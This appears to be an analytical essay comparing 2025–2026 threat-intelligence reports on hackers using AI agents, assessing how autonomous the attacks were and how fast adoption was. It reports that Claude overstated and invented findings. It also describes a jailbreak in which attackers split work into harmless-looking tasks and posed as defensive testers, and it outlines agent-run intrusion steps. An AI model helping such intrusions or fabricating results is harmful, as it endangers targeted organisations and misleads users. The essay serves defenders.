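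For ARTEX, "autonomous" is too strong if it means that nobody is in charge. In October, *ARTEX and Friends* used the more moderate phrase "highly-automated intrusions", which describes the ARTEX cases better. Aurora Blum and David Mainor co-wrote that paper and also worked on the November report, so the difference in tone is unlikely to reflect a disagreement between teams. According to Matthews, Google expects future tools to reduce the need for human involvement, which implies that some need remains.

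Other companies use similarly broad terms. Cisco Talos says it has seen "full automation of the attack chain" by such frameworks, but it lists movement through the network and data theft among what they will probably automate later, so its "full" chain seems to end soon after the break-in. Talos published this on 13 November, three days before Google's report, so Google's "first" probably means the first case that Google itself had identified.

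In July, an OpenAI agent had also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a hacker directing it. Otto notes that the incident did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. It is evidence of what agents can do unsupervised, but not of how criminals use them.

SecurityBrief Asia reported September's caveat in a narrow form that covers only fully autonomous attacks using zero-days. That form still holds because exploit_agent starts from published fixes.

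Hultquist was more measured than the slogan, saying attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", Matthews reports. This is consistent with the claim of autonomy, since an agent can exploit known flaws without human direction. Defenders can still protect themselves by fixing those flaws, but they now have to do it sooner.

In its statement, Google asked readers to imagine a hacker that never eats, sleeps or gets tired, and offered its product Google AI Threat Defense as the response. According to the description Mancini quotes, the product combines Gemini and other leading models with CodeMender, the agent that drafts fixes for flaws, Mandiant's expertise, and technology from Google's cloud security business Wiz for deciding which problems matter most. Hultquist's advice in the same statement was to "embrace agentic defense", which Google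 was selling.

A product of this kind could help a large company find flaws in its own programs and decide which to fix first. It is less obviously necessary against exploit_agent, because the website owners were running software that already had a fix available, and many could have protected themselves by turning on automatic updates. Large organisations often test updates before installing them, so they may need more than automatic updates.

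Most outside commentators agreed that something had changed, though some described it less dramatically. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes ARTEX and another framework, CyberStrikeAI, as key tools in attackers' operations. Trent sees a move from isolated stories to large-scale attacks, with a person who is "mostly steering, not typing". Trent's description is closer to the published evidence on ARTEX than Google's slogan is. Marchive (2026), in *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend*, writes that the wave of such attacks appeared in Asia in September and is still spreading, but that the situation is not hopeless.

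Costello told Information Age that well-funded state hackers still have an edge in long, sophisticated operations, while AI lets small criminal groups do work for which they might have needed a specialist. The ARTEX cases support his point about criminals, who used a public tool and a modest AI budget to gain abilities they would otherwise have had to hire or learn. VAPOR PANDA's campaign complicates his point about state hackers, because the China-linked group used the same free tool for a fast attack on hundreds of organisations rather than a long, careful operation against one.

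## What the reports show about the speed of adoption

Google reported in February that it had not seen autonomous agents at work in real operations, and in November it described attacks with no human in the loop. Hackers may have changed their methods well before Google published these reports. The table lists the main cases in the order they happened, as far as the dates are public. The first case is from outside Google's series. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to do most of the work of breaking into other organisations.

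| Case | Who acted | What the AI did | What people still did | Known harm | When it happened | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign | Chinese state-sponsored group | Found and exploited flaws, stole and sorted data | Built the framework, chose targets, approved key steps | A handful of break-ins | September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| UNC6418's phishing | Unattributed group | Looked up addresses and login details | Ran the phishing campaign | Phishing messages sent, no known victims | October to December 2025 | 12 February 2026 |
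| APT31's test plans | China-based state hackers | Analysed flaws and planned tests | Chose the American targets | None reported | October to December 2025 | 12 February 2026 |
| Zero-day exploit | Criminals | Wrote the exploit and may have found the flaw | Planned the attack | None confirmed | By early May 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| Hexstrike, Graphiti and Strix | Suspected China-linked group | Searched for weaknesses and checked them | Chose the targets and set up the tools | No break-in reported | By early May 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
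| Six-hour credential theft | Suspected criminal | Built the tool, scanned, fixed errors, collected credentials | Broke into the first cloud system, supplied the playbooks | Thousands of credentials stolen | April to June 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
| exploit_agent | Russian-speaking hackers | Worked out flaws from fixes, wrote and ran exploits | Set up the system; the rest is not public | Data stolen, perhaps partly with other tools | About August to October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |

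In Google's cases, AI took on more of the work from one report to the next. Anthropic's case doesn't fit this pattern, because it came first but was among the most automated. Harm didn't rise steadily. Of the six cases from Google's reports, only the six-hour campaign has both a confirmed theft and good evidence that agents carried it out.

### Publication dates and event dates

Google published the September report 208 days after the February one. Going by those dates, hackers would seem to have taken about seven months to move from being interested in agents to using them to steal thousands of credentials.

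The events were closer together than the publication dates. The February report covered activity up to 31 December 2025, and the six-hour campaign took place between 1 April and 30 June 2026, which leaves a gap of 91 to 181 days, or three to six months. The publication dates are further apart because the February report came out 43 days after its observation window closed, while the campaign was 70 to 160 days old when Google described it on 8 September.

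The time between the two publications equals the time between the events, plus the September report's delay, minus the February report's delay. If the campaign took place on 1 April, the publications are 91 + 160 − 43 = 208 days apart. If it took place on 30 June, the sum is 181 + 70 − 43, which is also 208 days.

The gap may be even shorter than three to six months. The suspected Chinese group in the May report had used Hexstrike and Strix against real organisations. If it did so between the February and May reports, that was only 43 to 131 days after the end of 2025. But as far as Google reported, those agents only looked for weaknesses. The length of the gap depends on whether "adoption" means trying an agent on a real target or succeeding with one.

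The dates are too imprecise to show whether adoption was speeding up. GTIG saw exploit_agent between about August and October, 32 to 213 days after the six-hour campaign. This second step could therefore have taken anywhere from a third as long as the first to more than twice as long. Google could narrow the range considerably by giving the month of each case, which would seldom identify a victim.

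### Anthropic's case from September 2025

Anthropic detected the Claude campaign in mid-September 2025, about two weeks before the period covered by Google's February report began. Attackers had therefore already used agents in successful break-ins before that period, and the three to six months are only the time between Google's own observations.

The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. During a ten-day investigation, it closed accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations when it considered this appropriate.

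The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. One copy might list a company's servers while another tested a password. Each job looked harmless on its own. The hackers also presented the work as defensive testing by a security company, which was similar to the story APT31 told Gemini.

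Claude worked through each stage, stopping at certain points for a person to decide what to do next. It scanned the target, found a flaw and wrote an exploit, and the operator decided whether to use it. After the break-in, Claude collected credentials and tested where they worked, but it needed approval to enter particularly sensitive systems. It also searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to spies, and the operator chose what to take. The framework recorded all this in Markdown files, so the hackers could resume an attack days later or pass it to another team. Anthropic estimated in its shorter summary that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

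Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the operation's pace, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. The operator's share of the time was therefore between about 1% and 14%, mostly below Anthropic's overall estimate of 10 to 20% for human effort. The estimate evidently isn't a simple share of hours, and Anthropic didn't explain how it weighed thousands of automated requests against one decision to attack.

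The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the framework, which people had to do first. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this took the most human effort. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. On his account, AI let a few skilled people do much more, which is different from letting unskilled people do the same.

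Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some early figures were also wrong. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which overstated the speed by a factor of hundreds. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was roughly the number it had targeted.

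### What the critics disputed

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to look for and that the hackers' techniques were all standard. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately with other companies and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but wrote that outsiders still didn't know how often people had stepped in or which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well. Both quotations come from CyberScoop.

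Academics raised similar doubts in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation "a hybrid model" and thought existing scripts could have been similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial but thought it important that AI had largely directed their sequence. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account probably overstated the AI's autonomy but was still a cause for concern.

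China disputes who was responsible. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* quotes an embassy spokesperson who called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and notes that independent agencies had not confirmed it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model, and suggested to CyberScoop that they had wanted to be noticed. Her suggestion is speculation, and state hackers do not always avoid American models, since APT31 and UNC795 used Gemini in the same year.

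These are good objections to the 80 to 90% figure, but they give little reason to doubt the date. Even if Claude did only half the work, agents were exploiting flaws and stealing data at least six months before the six-hour campaign. In one respect, agents did more in Anthropic's case, because the attacker in the six-hour campaign broke into the first cloud system without them. But people seem to have approved more of the later steps in Anthropic's case, so it is hard to say which campaign was more autonomous.

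This doesn't make Google's February statement false, because Google was writing only about what it had seen. But 25 days after the February report, Mandiant, another part of the company, published *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which places "AI-orchestrated espionage" earlier, in November 2025. Mandiant doesn't name the case, but Anthropic published its account that month.

Forecasts from the time were fairly accurate. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (16 November 2025) reported that experts had for months put fully autonomous attacks 12 to 18 months away. Axios thought Anthropic's case had shortened that timeline. Google's report on exploit_agent came out exactly a year after the article, which is the early end of the range if counted from the article's date. But Axios meant AI agents that carry out an entire operation with minimal human input, and the published details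 of exploit_agent cover only the steps from a software fix to an attack.

### Why the series is a poor measure of speed

Measuring the rate of adoption requires a count of hackers who use agents and a total to compare it with. The February report gives neither, and neither do press accounts of the later reports. For example, if Mandiant found agents in two of 250 break-ins one quarter and six of 250 the next, hackers could have tripled their use of agents, or investigators could have learned what to look for. Either way, investigators would have found no sign of agents in 244 of the second quarter's break-ins.

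The series also doesn't follow any one group over time, so the reports differ partly because they cover different hackers. UNC6418 looked up email addresses in late 2025, and a different group ran exploit_agent the next autumn. UNC6418 may still work the same way, and whoever built exploit_agent may have been experimenting with agents since 2025.

Google's evidence changed too, from mostly Gemini prompts in February to a Mandiant investigation in September and an open server in November. Prompts show what people are preparing, so this change alone could make it look as if hackers had moved from planning attacks to carrying them out.

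Each report also features the most striking cases of its quarter and gives less attention to ordinary attackers, who may have changed more slowly. Google has often presented these cases as a turning point. In November 2025 it described a "new operational phase", and Otto reports that Google also saw a "critical inflection point" that month. In May 2026 Google wrote of a move to "industrial-scale application" of AI. Google also has a commercial reason to describe change as sudden.

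Mandiant is a partial exception to this. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review of its investigations, Kutscher (2026) wrote that the company did not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. He heads Mandiant's consulting business, which would benefit from a more alarming conclusion. He wrote that most successful break-ins still came from basic human and organisational failures. *AI risk and resilience* had described the same year as a shift to "full operationalization" of AI. Both statements can be true if many hackers used AI in real attacks but would mostly have succeeded without it.

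### What other investigators found

Other organisations drew on their own evidence, so Google's change of sources can't explain their findings. The FBI traced attacks with ARTEX back to August. In April, The DFIR Report described the Bissa operator's daily use of AI tools. The operator's online storage dates back to September 2025, the month Anthropic detected GTG-1002. It is unclear when the operator started using AI, but the dates show that an operation can run for months before anyone reports on it.

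Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, which is undated, gives the most detailed case. It describes a ransomware attack in which agents took control of much of a company's systems in less than ten hours. The attacker got in through a publicly reachable API. Agents then mapped the internal network, searched the company's code for passwords and used what they found to reach the system that stored its most important credentials. They also stole keys to the company's cloud and used the company's own AI models for further work. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses.

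Unit 42 estimated that several red teams, the specialists who attack a client's systems to test them, would have needed about two weeks for the same attack. Counting every hour, two weeks is 336 hours, so the attack was at least 33 times faster. Counting only working time, at eight hours a day for ten days, it was about eight times faster. Unit 42 didn't say which comparison it meant, and it estimated the two weeks rather than testing red teams on the same network. Red teams also have to avoid damaging their client's systems, a constraint extortionists don't have.

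The evidence that AI was involved comes partly from the attacker, who told Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations about using leading models and agent frameworks. The attacker had good reason to exaggerate, but investigators also found parallel calls to several models, as well as Markdown files used to pass information between agents, which makes the claim believable. Unit 42's diagram shows a person setting the objectives and making the consequential decisions, although its account opens by saying the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously".

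Unit 42's figure of ten hours, Google's of six and the FBI's of under three measure different activities, so they don't show a trend. Unit 42's covers an attack on one company's internal systems, Google's covers building a tool and collecting credentials from many outsiders, and the FBI's covers only the time it took to gain privileged access. Each figure also comes from a notable case, and there is no average to compare it to.

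Most of these investigators also sell security services, so they share some of Google's incentives. The FBI doesn't, but its notice relied partly on private companies' research. The investigators' agreement is still good evidence that agents now do more of the work in some attacks, but much weaker evidence of how common those attacks are.

### First use, spread and effect

"Adoption" can mean that somebody has used agents in an attack, that many attackers use them, or that victims are worse off as a result. The evidence is much better for the first than for the other two.

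Hackers had used agents in successful break-ins by September 2025 at the latest. Three later claims to a "first" can all be true, because each describes a different kind of attack. Anthropic claimed the first documented large-scale attack without substantial human intervention. In November 2026 Google claimed the first case it had seen of hackers fully automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Ankura, a consulting firm, relays a claim from the security company Sysdig that JadePuffer was apparently the first ransomware operation that an AI agent conducted from start to finish. The attacker got in through a catalogued flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications.

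The spread of agents became easier to see in the second half of 2026. Hackers were using ARTEX about a month after its release, which is probably the best measure of speed in any of these cases because both dates are known. Markovic reports that attackers were also using CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI, and that some were experimenting with their own tools. Several groups were therefore using agents, not just one team running an experiment. Still, in the most automated case in Google's series, a comment on the exploit_agent server described its API keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", so whoever wrote it apparently considered the operation a trial.

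None of this gives the share of attackers who use agents. Kutscher gives no such figure for 2025, and the period covered by *M-Trends 2026* ended before the 2026 cases began. Mandiant does publish such shares for other methods. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and then passed the access to another, up from 4% in 2022. The same figure for agents, published every year, would show much more about adoption than another striking case, though it would cover only the break-ins Mandiant investigates.

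The effect on victims is even harder to measure, because that requires knowing what the attackers would have done without AI. GTG-1002 might have broken into the same companies more slowly with a team of ten, or it might have attacked only five of them. The Bissa operator's scanner could have found many of its victims without Claude Code. Agents clearly contributed to thefts, but the published cases don't show how many would not have happened without them.

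In Mandiant's overall figures, the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects it, rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to intruders who hid in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which organisations often don't monitor. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers. Dwell time measures detection, so it can rise even if every attacker works faster. For example, an agent that steals everything in three hours but remains unnoticed for a month has a dwell time of a month.

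Speed alone isn't evidence of AI. According to Kutscher, the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is over 1,300 times faster, a larger change than in any of the AI cases. It happened because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, instead of arranging a hand-off afterward.

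Kutscher also estimates that hackers' mean time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days, meaning they attacked on average a week before a fix was available. exploit_agent can't act that early because it needs the fix to start.

### What shorter attacks mean for defenders

Suppose a company's security team needs an hour to notice an alert, three hours to work out what happened, two to get permission to shut down a system and one to change the passwords. That seven-hour response is fast enough against an attack that takes two weeks, but it would leave less than three hours to spare against the attacker in Unit 42's case. In the intrusions with ARTEX that reached privileged access in under three hours, the team would still have been investigating the alert at that point.

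Buying a faster detection tool would save at most one of those seven hours. The company would gain more by deciding in advance which systems the team may shut down without asking and automating the steps. Unit 42 recommends cancelling credentials, ending logged-in sessions, stopping automatic software builds and isolating cloud accounts, all at once.

Doing these things at the same time matters because, in Unit 42's case, the agents had set up several separate ways back into the company, including login keys, cloud accounts and programs that restarted automatically. If a team closed these one at a time, an agent would have time to return through another and open a new one. But an automatic shutdown triggered by a false alarm could lock out a hospital's doctors or stop a shop from taking payments, so organisations have to choose which systems they can risk disconnecting by mistake.

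Some protections don't depend on how fast defenders react. The agents in Unit 42's case tried to plant hidden access in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but controls on changes to those files stopped them. Unit 42 advises companies to require several people to review such changes. This works as well against an agent as against a human hacker, because the agent can't speed up the reviewers. The same is true of a fix that is already installed or a stolen key that has already expired.

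Fast agents are also easier to notice. Markovic reports that GTIG says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and expects later versions to be stealthier. Unit 42 suggests watching for bursts of API requests, many simultaneous logins and sudden use of AI models by unfamiliar accounts. Kutscher advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because a second group may already have what it needs to attack.

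Quarterly reports can come too late to warn defenders about a particular tool. Hackers were using ARTEX by August, two to three months before Google published its advice on 30 October. Defenders who waited for that advice would have acted too late for the first attacks, although most of the basic precautions were available long before.

Spies who work slowly also remain a problem. Some intruders who used the BRICKSTORM malware stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, according to Kutscher, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. A company that detects an intruder that late may be able to disconnect every affected system within minutes but never learn how the intruder got in.
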